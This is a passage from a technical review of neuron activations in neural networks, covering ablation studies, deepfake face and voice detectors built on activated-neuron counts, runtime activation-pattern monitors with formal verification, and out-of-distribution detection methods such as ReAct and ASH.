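Removing the largest activations did far more damage than removing random ones, and it left more neurons close to switching on or off. Suppose a neuron receives a massive value of 100 through a weight of 0.5, while everything else adds between −3 and 3 to its sum. The sum is then always positive, between 47 and 53. Without the massive value, the sum would be between −3 and 3, and a small change to the input might switch the neuron on or off.

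Fahradyan and colleagues connect this stability to resistance to adversarial examples. When they removed the four largest activations in the GPT model, the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. However, a neuron that stays on for every input doesn't help a monitor tell inputs apart, because its label is always the same.

### Neurons that respond to one class

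If strongly activated neurons were the critical ones, we might expect neurons that respond strongly to a single class to be especially important for classification. Researchers usually measure this preference with a class selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the neuron's average output for the class that activates it most, and *μ*<sub>rest</sub> is its average output for all other classes. A neuron that averages 4 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 3/5, or 0.6, while one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

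Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Removing highly selective maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Selective maps were somewhat less important in the early layers, and selectivity and importance were unrelated in the later layers. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports that removing any single neuron usually has little effect on accuracy.

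Selectivity is also a poor measure of how much information a neuron carries about the class. Suppose a digit classifier has one neuron that outputs 1 for a single digit and 0 for the rest, and another that outputs 1 for five of the ten digits and 0 for the rest. The first has a selectivity of 1 and carries 0.47 bits about the digit, while the second has a selectivity of 0.38 and carries 1 bit. A network could therefore rely on unselective neurons because they carry more information about the class.

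Later studies partly disagree. Amjad and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, removed neurons both one at a time and cumulatively. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their single-neuron removals confirmed the result, but their cumulative removals suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. In contrast, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) progressively removed neurons from a fully trained ResNet-50 and found that removing the most selective first did less damage than removing neurons in random order.

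Some of the conflict comes from whether researchers measured overall accuracy or accuracy for each class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, review work in which removing selective units reduced accuracy for particular classes, though not always the classes that activated those units most. Accuracy for other classes sometimes rose, so overall accuracy hid the loss. Even without such a rise, a drop from 95% to 65% in one of ten equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only three percentage points.

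A recent experiment on sound fits this explanation. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) silenced 26 neurons in a general-purpose audio model that responded specifically to both classical music and jazz. This affected genre classification more than silencing random neurons did, and a test on a second dataset, CREMA-D, gave a similar result.

Leavitt and Morcos also tested the role of selectivity without removing neurons, by adding a term to the training objective that discouraged it. They found that networks did not need selective neurons, and that in some cases learning them impaired performance.

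None of these studies directly tests the claim in *DeepSonar*, because selectivity describes a neuron's average behaviour, not its output on a single input. A neuron that responds only to dogs is inactivated on most photographs, so removing it changes nothing on those. The studies do undermine the idea that a classifier depends most on the neurons that respond strongly to one class.

### Limits of ablation

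The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the neuron's output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes zero as an arbitrary choice that can push a model well outside its usual range. An unusual zero can even act as a strong signal to later parts of the network, as *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out. The main alternatives are these:

- Mean ablation uses the neuron's average output over many inputs.
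- Resample ablation uses its output on another input.
- Optimal ablation, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), uses the constant that does the least damage.

Zero and mean ablation can rank the same neurons in opposite orders. Suppose neuron G outputs 5.1 on the current input and 5.0 on average, while neuron H outputs 0.2 now and 2.0 on average. Both have outgoing weights of 1.

| Neuron | Current output | Average output | Change in the next sum with zero ablation | Change in the next sum with mean ablation |
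|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5.1 | 5.0 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| H | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | +1.8 |

G appears far more influential than H under zero ablation, but the order reverses under mean ablation because H's low output distinguishes this input from others. Massive activations resemble G. Mean ablation is usually the more relevant test for a detector that has to tell inputs apart, but the activation sparsity experiments all use zero ablation.

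The choice of replacement value also matters when the neurons are chosen at random. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) removed increasing shares of the attention neurons in two language models. Replacing each output with its most common value did the least damage, followed closely by the average and then zero, while random resampling did by far the most. Two studies that remove the same neurons can therefore report very different damage if they replace the outputs differently.

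A second difficulty is that other parts of the network can make up for a removed neuron. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one may have no effect, even though removing both does severe damage. Amjad and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of removing each alone. Testing neurons one at a time can therefore underestimate their importance.

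Some of this apparent self-repair is a side effect of normalisation. If a hidden state has the entries 3 and 4, its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8. Setting the first entry to zero reduces the length to 4, so the second normalised entry rises from 0.8 to 1.0, even though no other part of the model has compensated for the removed entry. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes up to about 30% of self-repair to this effect on average. It recommends either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the hidden state most, or keeping the normalisation fixed during the experiment.

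*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the rest may not be repair either. Suppose one component adds 5 to a result and another, reacting to the first, subtracts 2. Removing the first also ends the subtraction, so the result falls by 3 instead of 5. The second component has only stopped counteracting the first, although it seems to have compensated for the loss.

The last problem is that hidden states and SwiGLU outputs, like tanh outputs, can be strongly negative, and the rules from *DeepXplore* and *DeepSonar* would label such values inactivated. In LLaMA2-13B, the two massive entries average about −1,278 and −788, so they fall below any threshold of zero or more, and top-k selection by largest output would also miss them. Yet when Sun, Chen and colleagues set these two entries to zero, the model's perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729.

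## Detecting synthetic faces and voices from activated neurons

Ablation shows how much a network depends on its strongly activated neurons, but not whether those neurons help distinguish kinds of input. *FakeSpotter* and *DeepSonar* use them to tell real inputs from fake ones. Both detectors were very accurate on some collections of fakes, so the monitored networks clearly respond differently to the real and fake inputs in those collections. It is less clear that the activated neurons account for this accuracy.

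### From an input to a short list of numbers

Neither detector starts with a network trained to find fakes. Wang and colleagues take an existing network that recognises people, by their faces in *FakeSpotter* and by their voices in *DeepSonar*, and leave its weights unchanged. They expect such a network to represent fine details that differ between real and synthetic inputs. The procedure has four steps:

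1. Pass real and fake training inputs through the recognition network and record the outputs of its convolutional and fully connected layers.
2. Reduce each layer to one count, the number of neurons above the layer-mean threshold. *DeepSonar* also tries a second feature, the layer's five largest output values.
3. Join the numbers from all the monitored layers into one list per input, and train a small classifier to label the lists real or fake.
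4. Process each new input in the same way and give its list to the classifier.

The first version of *FakeSpotter* (2019) used a linear classifier in the third step. The final version (2020) and *DeepSonar* use a neural network with five fully connected layers.

The second step discards almost all the detail about neuron activity. VGG-Face, one of the face recognition networks, has about 63,000 neurons, but the detector reduces each photograph to a list of 19 counts, one for each layer it monitors. Using the five largest values from each layer instead would give a list of 95 numbers. According to the published formulas, neither list records which neurons were activated.

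The pseudocode in the first version of *FakeSpotter* also differs from the printed formula in its thresholds, which is more serious than the discrepancy in the divisor. It computes two thresholds for each layer, one from fake faces and one from real faces, and applies each to the training faces of its own class. This would build the correct answer into the training data, and nobody could apply the rule to a new face, whose class is unknown. The printed formula has a single threshold computed from both classes, which Wang and colleagues presumably used.

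### Results on synthetic faces

The first version monitored three face recognition networks. Its detectors classified 78.2% of the test faces correctly with VGG-Face, 80.5% with OpenFace and 84.8% with FaceNet. Three standard image classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained to find fakes directly scored between 58.9% and 70.1%.

The comparison makes the detectors based on neuron counts look better than it should, because they were tested on a different mix of faces. The image classifiers were tested on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake faces, so always answering "real" would have scored 50%. The neuron-count detectors were tested on 1,000 real and 500 fake faces, so always answering "real" would have scored 66.7%. The paper also plots the counts for four fake faces and describes them as similar, but it plots none for real faces, which might have produced similar counts too.

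For the final version, Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each source of fakes, using 5,000 real and 5,000 fake faces for each. Accuracy was 98.6% for PGGAN and 91.8% for StyleGAN2, two generators that create entire faces. It was only 70.5% for DFDC, the Deepfake Detection Challenge's collection of videos in which software has altered or replaced people's faces.

The paper reports an AUC of 66.8% on Celeb-DF v2, another collection of face-swap videos. This means that, given one real and one fake input, the detector ranked the fake as more suspicious about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the threshold used to separate real from fake.

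Wang and colleagues did not test a detector trained on one generator against fakes from another. The 98.6% therefore measures how well the method recognises fakes from a generator it was trained on. An investigator with a suspicious photograph usually doesn't know which generator to train for.

### Results on synthetic voices

*DeepSonar* uses three datasets. FoR contains English speech from seven text-to-speech systems, including commercial ones. MC-TTS contains Mandarin speech from Baidu's text-to-speech system. Sprocket-VC contains voice conversions, in which a program changes a recording of one speaker to sound like another. Wang and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The error counts below are calculated from the published accuracies and dataset sizes.

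| Dataset | Accuracy with counts | Accuracy with top five values | Approximate errors with counts | Approximate errors with top five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoR | 89.27% | 99.98% | 1,156 in 10,774 | 2 in 10,774 |
| Sprocket-VC | 99.89% | 100% | 1 in 1,318 | 0 in 1,318 |
| MC-TTS | 99.75% | 100% | 6 in 2,405 | 0 in 2,405 |

The abstract's figure of 98.1% is the average of these six accuracies, so it hides the weak result for counts on FoR.

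The gap on FoR suggests that output values carry information about fakes that the counts lose. For example, two clips might each activate 120 neurons in a layer, while the largest output is 3 on one clip and 9 on the other. But the top-five list also has five times as many numbers as the counts, and it describes only the strongest outputs, whereas a count depends on how many outputs exceed the layer's average. Counting at several thresholds in each layer might have closed part of the gap.

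The more successful feature doesn't use on/off labels. Top-k selection labels five neurons in each layer as activated on every clip, and the feature omits which five, so the classifier can learn only from their output values. *DeepSonar*'s near-perfect results are therefore evidence about the size of a layer's strongest outputs. Only the neuron counts test on/off labels, and their results were clearly worse on the most varied dataset.

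Wang and colleagues also report AUC for these experiments, but their figures seem to be accuracy averaged over the two classes. Using neuron counts on the FoR dataset, the detector misclassified 11.93% of one class and 9.46% of the other. This gives an average accuracy of 89.30%, which matches the reported AUC. The two measures are equal when AUC is calculated from the detector's final real-or-fake answers instead of its scores.

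Wang and colleagues also used AUC to test robustness, altering 500 real and 500 fake clips from FoR. They tested only the top-five feature and averaged the drop in AUC over several strengths of each alteration.

| Alteration | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Resampling | none |
| Change of speed | under 5% |
| Engine or thunderstorm noise | under 7% |
| Indoor noises other than footsteps | under 10% |
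| Pitch shift | under 15% |
| Fireworks or train noise | under 18% |
| Footsteps | nearly 20% |
| Wind or rain | nearly 25% |

The detector scored almost 100% on unaltered clips, so a fall of nearly 25% leaves it a little above 75%. Wang and colleagues explain the losses under pitch shift by noting that large shifts make the words hard to hear. Their formula for noise strength gives twice the usual decibel value. If they applied it as printed, a level they list as 35 is 17.5 decibels by the standard definition, and the noise was considerably louder than listed.

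### The missing comparison with other neurons

To show that activated neurons are the right ones to monitor, an experimenter would change only the choice of neurons and keep the recognition network, classifier and data the same. Neither paper reports such a comparison with inactivated neurons, random neurons or all neurons.

Some versions of this control would be uninformative. Counts of inactivated neurons would give the classifier the same information as counts of activated ones. The five smallest outputs of a ReLU layer would usually all be zero, so a detector based on them would fail. A more useful control would compare the top five values with the outputs of five neurons chosen at random and then kept fixed, or with the layer's average output. If the average worked just as well, the detector would be responding to the overall strength of the layer's output, and it wouldn't need to single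 out any neurons.

*DeepSonar* compares its method with an earlier detector that looks for unusual correlations between frequencies in the sound itself. That detector averaged 66.4% accuracy on the three datasets. It uses no recognition network and has a different classifier, so we can't tell from its low score which part of *DeepSonar* is responsible for the improvement.

The only evidence comparing activated neurons with complete layer outputs is a set of t-SNE maps made by Wang and colleagues. t-SNE arranges high-dimensional data on a flat map so that similar items lie close together. One map used standard acoustic features, one used the raw outputs of the monitored layers, and one used the top five values. The voices formed several clusters in the map of raw outputs, but only two, one real and one fake, in the map of the top five values.

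The t-SNE map is weak evidence that selecting neurons improves detection. Several clusters can be as easy to classify as two if each contains only real or only fake voices. The clusters might correspond to individual speakers, since the network is meant to tell speakers apart. How a t-SNE map looks also depends on its settings, and the distances between clusters can be misleading. The raw outputs contain all the information in the top five values, so a suitable classifier with enough training data could do at least as well with the raw outputs. Wang and colleagues argue that selecting a few values makes the task easier for a small classifier. That may be true, but to show it they would have had to train such a classifier on the raw outputs and report its accuracy.

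### Differences between the recordings

The real and fake voices in these datasets differ in more than whether they are synthetic. In MC-TTS, the real clips are recordings of Chinese lectures, while in the fake ones Baidu's system reads ancient Chinese poetry. A classifier could reach 100% by distinguishing lectures from poems, or lecture-hall acoustics from a clean digital signal. The real voices in FoR come from speech datasets, TED talks and YouTube videos, so a classifier could also identify them by the effects of room acoustics and microphones.

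Using the same sources for training and testing hides this problem. If all the real training clips contain room echo and none of the fake ones do, the same will be true of the test clips, and a detector of echoes will get an excellent score. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a review of the field, warns that machine learning will exploit flaws in how researchers build their datasets and that the published results will be too optimistic.

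Even recent benchmarks can have such flaws. For *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) collected 3,028 real clips and 4,600 synthetic ones, then added noise, compression and other alterations to the synthetic clips only. One detector's error rate fell from 26.7% to 17.4% when the synthetic clips had strong white noise. Sharma and Wang suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently, but the detector may simply have been separating noisy clips from clean ones.

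The same benchmark offers some evidence on how much the recognition network contributes by itself. Sharma and Wang averaged the final outputs of ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker recognition network, for real speech. They then scored each clip by its distance from that average, without training on any fakes or selecting activated neurons. They measured performance by the equal error rate, which is the share of real clips wrongly flagged when the threshold is set so that the detector misses the same share of fake clips. Guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

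The network's equal error rate was 28.5% for text-to-speech and 52.5% for voice conversion. On two of the text-to-speech systems, GLM-TTS and CosyVoice 3, it was only 10.2% and 11.5%. A speaker recognition network can therefore separate some synthetic speech from real speech with a very simple score, although it is again unclear how much of this comes from differences in the recordings. Such differences could also explain part of *DeepSonar*'s accuracy. The poor result on voice conversion makes sense for a network that recognises speakers, because good conversion reproduces the target speaker's voice. *DeepSonar* scored 100% on converted voices, but it had been trained on output from the same conversion program.

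### Counting activated neurons in matched images

A fairer test compares each real image with a fake that shows the same things. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, did this with 793 photographs of scenes such as streets and bathrooms. For each one, they generated one fake from a list of the objects in the photograph and another from both the list and the photograph. They passed all the images through a network trained to recognise scenes and compared the activations of the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer.

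A neuron counts as activated if its output is at least 80% of its own maximum over all the real images. The main comparison leaves out any neuron whose output is zero on either image of the pair, which removes the clearest cases of a neuron being on for one image and off for the other.

Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the comparison with degraded copies of the real photographs in place of the fakes.

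| Real photograph compared with | Pairs with different counts, out of 793 | Share of those pairs in which the real photograph activated more neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fake made from a list of objects | 402 | 60.0% |
| Fake made from the photograph and the list | 348 | 68.1% |
| Copy with medium blur | 302 | 60.6% |
| Copy with mild blur | 295 | 51.5% |
| Copy with JPEG compression | 304 | 41.8% |

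Real photographs tended to activate more neurons than their fakes, and Sen Sarma and colleagues found the same tendency with a second network, a second set of photographs and a second image generator. This supports the basic assumption in *FakeSpotter* that the number of activated neurons can differ between real and synthetic images.

The difference is too small to be of much use alone. Suppose a detector were given both images of a pair, chose the one with more activated neurons as the real one, and guessed when the counts were equal. It would be right in about 55% of the pairs with the first kind of fake and 58% with the second. *FakeSpotter* uses a trained classifier to combine counts from many layers, so it could do better, but it has to classify each photograph without a matching one for comparison.

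The other difficulty is that medium blur lowered the counts about as often as the first kind of fake did, so a low count may reflect missing detail rather than a synthetic origin. A detector that relied on low counts would flag genuine photographs that were slightly out of focus. Sen Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that blur is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the milder alterations did not reproduce the effect.

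Another of their tests is much weaker evidence than it seems. They selected the neurons that each real photograph activated and counted how many of these its fake also activated. The average fell from 0.80 for the real photographs to 0.06 for fakes made from a list of objects. But the real photograph activates all the selected neurons by definition, so its fake can only match that number or fall below it. The average also fell, to 0.48, for compressed copies of the real photographs. The reverse test, starting from the neurons that the fake activates, would show how much of the drop comes from the selection.

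### Later detectors that use inner layers

Some recent detectors still read the inner layers of an existing network but drop the activation threshold. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They pass an image and a slightly blurred copy through the network and compare the outputs at one middle layer. If the outputs differ too much, the detector labels the image as AI-generated, on the assumption that blurring changes the outputs less for real images.

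The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of outputs, **e** for the original and **e**′ for the blurred copy:

$$S = \frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{e}'}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}'\rVert}$$

Every output contributes to this score, whether large, small or negative. If the original gives outputs of 3, 0 and −4 and the blurred copy gives 3, 0 and −2, the similarity is (9 + 8) / (5 × 3.61), or 0.94. With a threshold of zero, the third neuron would count as inactivated for both images, which would hide the only difference between their outputs.

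Huang and colleagues used labelled images only to choose the layer and did not retrain the network. Their method's AUC averaged 0.93 on GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators, and ranged from 0.80 for Wukong to nearly 1.00 for GLIDE. With the same layer, the AUC was 0.89 on Forensics Small, which contains images from 4,803 generator models. RIGID, the better of two earlier methods that compare images at the final layer, scored 0.81 on GenImage and 0.64 on Forensics Small, although it also differs in how it alters the images.

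These results support part of the reasoning in *FakeSpotter*, that inner layers hold traces of synthesis which the final layer has lost. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that early layers generate many features and later layers discard those irrelevant to the network's own task, which may include the small irregularities that distinguish a fake. None of this depends on whether a neuron is activated. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025), a study of how a vision-language model distinguishes real from fake faces, likewise uses all the outputs of five layers.

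### Detection of current fakes

*FakeSpotter* and *DeepSonar* learned to detect fakes from generators available in 2020 or earlier. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* describes generalising to unseen generation methods as the hardest problem in the field. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks contain no speech from the newest text-to-speech designs of 2024 and 2025, and that detectors learn the peculiarities of laboratory data.

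Sharma and Wang measured the effect by testing eight existing systems, seven dedicated detectors and the speaker recognition network, on speech from ten recent generators without retraining. The best system had an equal error rate of 28.98%, and four had rates of 47% or more, which is close to guessing or worse. No system got below 41% on Seed-VC, a voice conversion program. Ordinary MP3 compression also raised the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%.

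*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared people with a machine-learning detector in 2021 and again in 2026, when the test included 138 sources of fake speech from ten families of generator. The detector's accuracy hardly changed, from 95.5% to 94.5%, and it stayed above 84% on every family. People recognised fakes about as well as before, but their accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1% because they had become more suspicious of all speech. The contrast with Sharma and Wang's results suggests that new generators don't defeat every detector, and that performance depends heavily on the detector, its training data and how the test treats the recordings.

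Fake video has also changed since the face swaps in DFDC and Celeb-DF v2. Current generators can create an entire scene from a written description, including the speaker, the room and the movement. *DF26* (2026), a benchmark for such videos, contains 271 real and 2,420 generated clips of people speaking in public. A detector that called every clip fake would be 89.9% accurate, so accuracy alone would be a poor measure of performance. A method that monitors a face recognition network may also miss evidence that lies outside the face.

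## Detecting unfamiliar and adversarial inputs from activations

A runtime monitor learns only from the network's ordinary training data and flags any input that produces unusual activations. Unlike *FakeSpotter* and *DeepSonar*, which learn from labelled fakes, it needs no examples of the inputs it should flag. It therefore suits out-of-distribution inputs, such as a scooter in front of a self-driving car whose network was trained to recognise only cars and pedestrians.

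### Storing the on/off patterns from training

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor from on/off patterns at a threshold of zero. Once training has finished, they pass the training images through the network again. For each class, they store the on/off pattern of one layer near the output for every image that the network classifies correctly. When the network later assigns a new image to class *c*, the monitor compares the image's pattern *p* with the set *Z<sub>c</sub>* of patterns stored for that class. It raises a warning if even the nearest one is more than γ neurons away:

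$$\min_{q \in Z_c} H(p, q) > \gamma$$

Here *H* is the Hamming distance between two patterns. Suppose that, for one class, the monitor has stored two patterns from the six-neuron layer, 011111 (only A off) and 111101 (only E off). The table shows what happens with three new images that the network assigns to this class.

| New pattern, A to F | Distance to 011111 | Distance to 111101 | Warning at γ = 0? | At γ = 1? | At γ = 2? |
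|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011111 | 0 | 2 | no | no | no |
| 011101 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| 110001 | 4 | 2 | yes | yes | no |

A larger γ allows small variations but also admits many patterns that no training image produced. In a layer of 40 neurons, one stored pattern matches only itself at γ = 0, 41 patterns at γ = 1 and 821 at γ = 2.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on the 40-neuron last hidden layer of a digit classifier. The test images were ordinary digits, so the results measure how well warnings identify the network's mistakes, not unfamiliar inputs. The first two columns of results below give the published rates, and the counts are calculated from those rates, assuming the test used the standard 10,000 images.

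| γ | Images with a warning | Warnings that were errors | Errors with a warning, out of 119 | Correct images with a warning, out of 9,881 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 82 | 684 |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 44 | 157 |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 19 | 41 |

The network misclassified 1.19% of all images, so an image that triggered a warning at γ = 2 was about 27 times as likely as an average one to be misclassified. At that setting, though, the monitor missed 100 of the 119 errors. At γ = 0 it caught more than two-thirds of them, but gave about eight false warnings for every correct one.

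In a second test, on a traffic sign classifier, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop sign class. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the warning rate from 32.92% to 4.58% and raised the share of warnings that were errors from 10.13% to 54.54%. The published percentages exactly match a test set of 240 images, in which case the last figure represents six errors among eleven warnings. They didn't compare the monitor with the simplest alternative, flagging images on which the network's confidence is low.

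A warning means that no correctly classified training image of that class had a pattern within the chosen distance, so the decision is less well supported but not necessarily wrong.

This monitor gives activated neurons no priority because it relies on the Hamming distance. In the traffic sign network, Cheng and colleagues monitored a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons, choosing those where a change in output would change the class score most. For the last hidden layer, these are the neurons with the largest outgoing weights, regardless of how strongly an input activates them.

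They had to select neurons because they stored the patterns in binary decision diagrams, a compact format that in practice handles only about 200 neurons. The 2023 overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes later monitors that count the differences between two patterns instead of using the diagrams.

### Storing ranges of values

An on/off pattern doesn't record how strong a neuron's output is. In the earlier example, neuron B's output of 0.2 was twice its highest value in training, but the pattern shows only that B was on. A min–max monitor would catch this, because it stores each neuron's training range, as *DeepGauge* does, and flags any input that takes a neuron outside that range.

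A min–max monitor checks each neuron separately, so it misses unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons each ranged from 0 to 2 in training but were never on together. An input that makes both output 1 stays within both ranges, although its on/off pattern is new.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) combines the two approaches. It divides each neuron's possible outputs into intervals and stores the combination of intervals that each training input produces. Two bits per neuron can encode four intervals. A robust version also stores every combination that could result from a limited change to a training input's features, so changes within that limit cannot trigger a warning.

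*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* points out that the Hamming distance no longer has a physical meaning when several bits describe one neuron, as finer intervals require. Suppose the codes for four intervals, from lowest to highest, are 00, 01, 10 and 11. An output that moves from the second interval to the third changes two bits, while one that moves further, from the first to the third, changes only one. A monitor that tolerates a difference of one bit would then accept the larger change and reject the smaller one.

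### Activation patterns as specifications

The monitors above rely on a correlation between familiar patterns and correct decisions. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) used on/off patterns to prove statements about a network's decisions. Such a proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the network should do. The usual specification is that the label of a reference image should stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

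Geng and colleagues argue that specifications of this kind cannot cover new images. They show a test image of a 1 whose closest training image differs from it by 0.53 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 is 0.2 away from the same training image. Any region around the training image large enough to include the test image therefore also includes the adversarial example, so the specification is false for that region.

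Their alternative describes a class by the neurons that its members usually switch on and the neurons that they usually leave off. For each neuron *k*, they count the number *c<sub>k</sub>* of training images of class ℓ that activate it, out of all the images *S*<sub>ℓ</sub> of that class. They then set a level δ above 0.5 and sort the neurons:

$$\text{expected on: } \frac{c_k}{|S_\ell|} \ge \delta, \qquad\qquad \text{expected off: } \frac{c_k}{|S_\ell|} \le 1-\delta$$

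An input follows the pattern only if every neuron in the first group is on and every neuron in the second is off. The states of all other neurons don't matter.

They illustrate this with a network of six neurons that sorts points on a plane into two classes. Ten of the training points belong to the second class, and the table shows the result of applying the rule to them.

| Neuron | Points that activate it | Pattern at δ = 1 | Pattern at δ = 0.9 | Pattern at δ = 0.8 |
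|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 10 | ignored | ignored | on |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | on | on | on |
| 3 | 0 of 10 | off | off | off |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | off | off | off |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | on | on | on |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | ignored | off | off |
| Points that follow the pattern | | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

(The pattern printed in the paper has neuron 4 on and neuron 5 off. None of the ten points would follow it, so this is probably a slip.)

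Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, which makes it stricter. Geng and colleagues measured the effect on the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The totals below are sums of their figures for the ten digits.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
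| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

They then used Marabou, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists. For the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network labels every input that follows the pattern as a 1, whether or not it resembles any training image. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1. The 84% coverage claimed in the abstract is for this digit only, and coverage for all ten digits at the same δ is 78%.

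The looser pattern at δ = 1 was much less useful. Within a distance of 0.2 from the training image of a 1, Marabou ruled out only two of the nine wrong labels. It found counterexamples for four and ran out of time on the other three.

A second set of proofs concerned seven digit images with known adversarial examples. Marabou proved that changes of up to 0.05 per pixel could not alter the label of any of the seven, as long as the changed image still followed the class's pattern at δ = 0.99. For six of them, it proved the same for changes of up to 0.3. The adversarial examples don't follow the pattern, so a monitor that checked the pattern would flag them.

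The method was weaker on CIFAR-10 photographs. With changes of up to 0.12 per pixel and δ = 0.9, Marabou succeeded for three of seven images, and it checked only one wrong label for each. If patterns at δ = 0.9 cover as small a share of photographs as they do of digits, the guarantee would apply to few new photographs.

The proofs also guarantee only which label the network will give, not that the label matches what the image shows. Even a meaningless image is guaranteed to get the label 1 if it follows the verified pattern for a 1.

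Two patterns can contradict each other only because they list the neurons that should be off as well as those that should be on. Geng and colleagues wanted to show that no input could follow the patterns of two digits at once. At δ = 1 they could construct such an input for every pair of digits, but at δ = 0.99 they proved that none exists for any pair. For some pairs the proof is immediate, because a neuron that must be on for one digit must be off for the other. The off neurons have to be listed separately because each pattern ignores some neurons, so a neuron missing from the "on" list isn't necessarily expected to be off.

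*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) argues that most research on activation patterns finds only statistical correlations, and proposes the same approach of identifying a pattern and then verifying it. The networks verified so far are small. The digit classifiers have four or six layers of 256 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network has 2,568 ReLUs.

Other methods try to detect adversarial examples without offering proofs. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) learns from ordinary inputs what activations usually look like within each layer and how they relate from one layer to the next. Checking the relation between layers can catch an input that looks normal in each layer but resembles one class in an earlier layer and a different class in a later one. An attacker who knows how a monitor works can weaken it by searching for altered inputs that fool the network but keep the activations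 within the monitor's limits.

### Clipping strong outputs and removing weak ones

Another group of methods detects out-of-distribution inputs by altering a layer's outputs and reading a score from the end of the network. Most of them use the energy score. If *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the network's raw score for class *i* before it calculates probabilities, the energy score is

$$S(x) = \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

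Ordinary inputs usually produce high class scores, so a low *S* suggests an out-of-distribution input. Researchers measure success by AUC and by FPR95, the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. A lower FPR95 is better.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that out-of-distribution photographs push a few neurons in the last hidden layer to unusually high outputs, which can raise the class scores and make the network overconfident. *ReAct* therefore lowers every output above a limit *c* to *c* itself. *ASH*, the method of Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead sets most of the lowest outputs on each input to zero. It has three versions, which differ in what they do with the remaining outputs:

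- ASH-P leaves them unchanged.
- ASH-B makes them all equal, sharing out the total that the layer had before the removal.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(*s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub>), where *s*<sub>1</sub> is the layer's total before the removal and *s*<sub>2</sub> is the total after it.

A made-up layer of four neurons, all feeding a single class score through weights of 1, illustrates these changes. The energy score is then the sum of the four outputs. In this example, *ASH* removes the two lowest outputs.

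| | Ordinary input | Out-of-distribution input |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 | 4.0, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| Score without changes | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Score with *ReAct*, *c* = 1 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Score with ASH-P | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Score with ASH-S | 12.1 | 11.4 |

Without changes to the activations, one very strong neuron gives the out-of-distribution input the higher score. *ReAct* corrects this by limiting that neuron's output. ASH-P makes the error worse, but ASH-S corrects it because its multiplier is larger when the removed outputs made up more of the total. These weak outputs therefore still affect the score through *s*<sub>1</sub>.

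*ReAct* lowered the average FPR95 of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, from 58.4% to 31.4% over four collections of out-of-distribution photographs. Sun and colleagues set *c* so that 90% of the outputs on ordinary inputs fell below it. With *c* at the 65th percentile, FPR95 rose to 74.6%, worse than with no clipping, and the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.1% to 67.1%. Clipping therefore helps when it affects only the extreme outputs, which do the harm, and preserves the useful differences among moderately strong ones.

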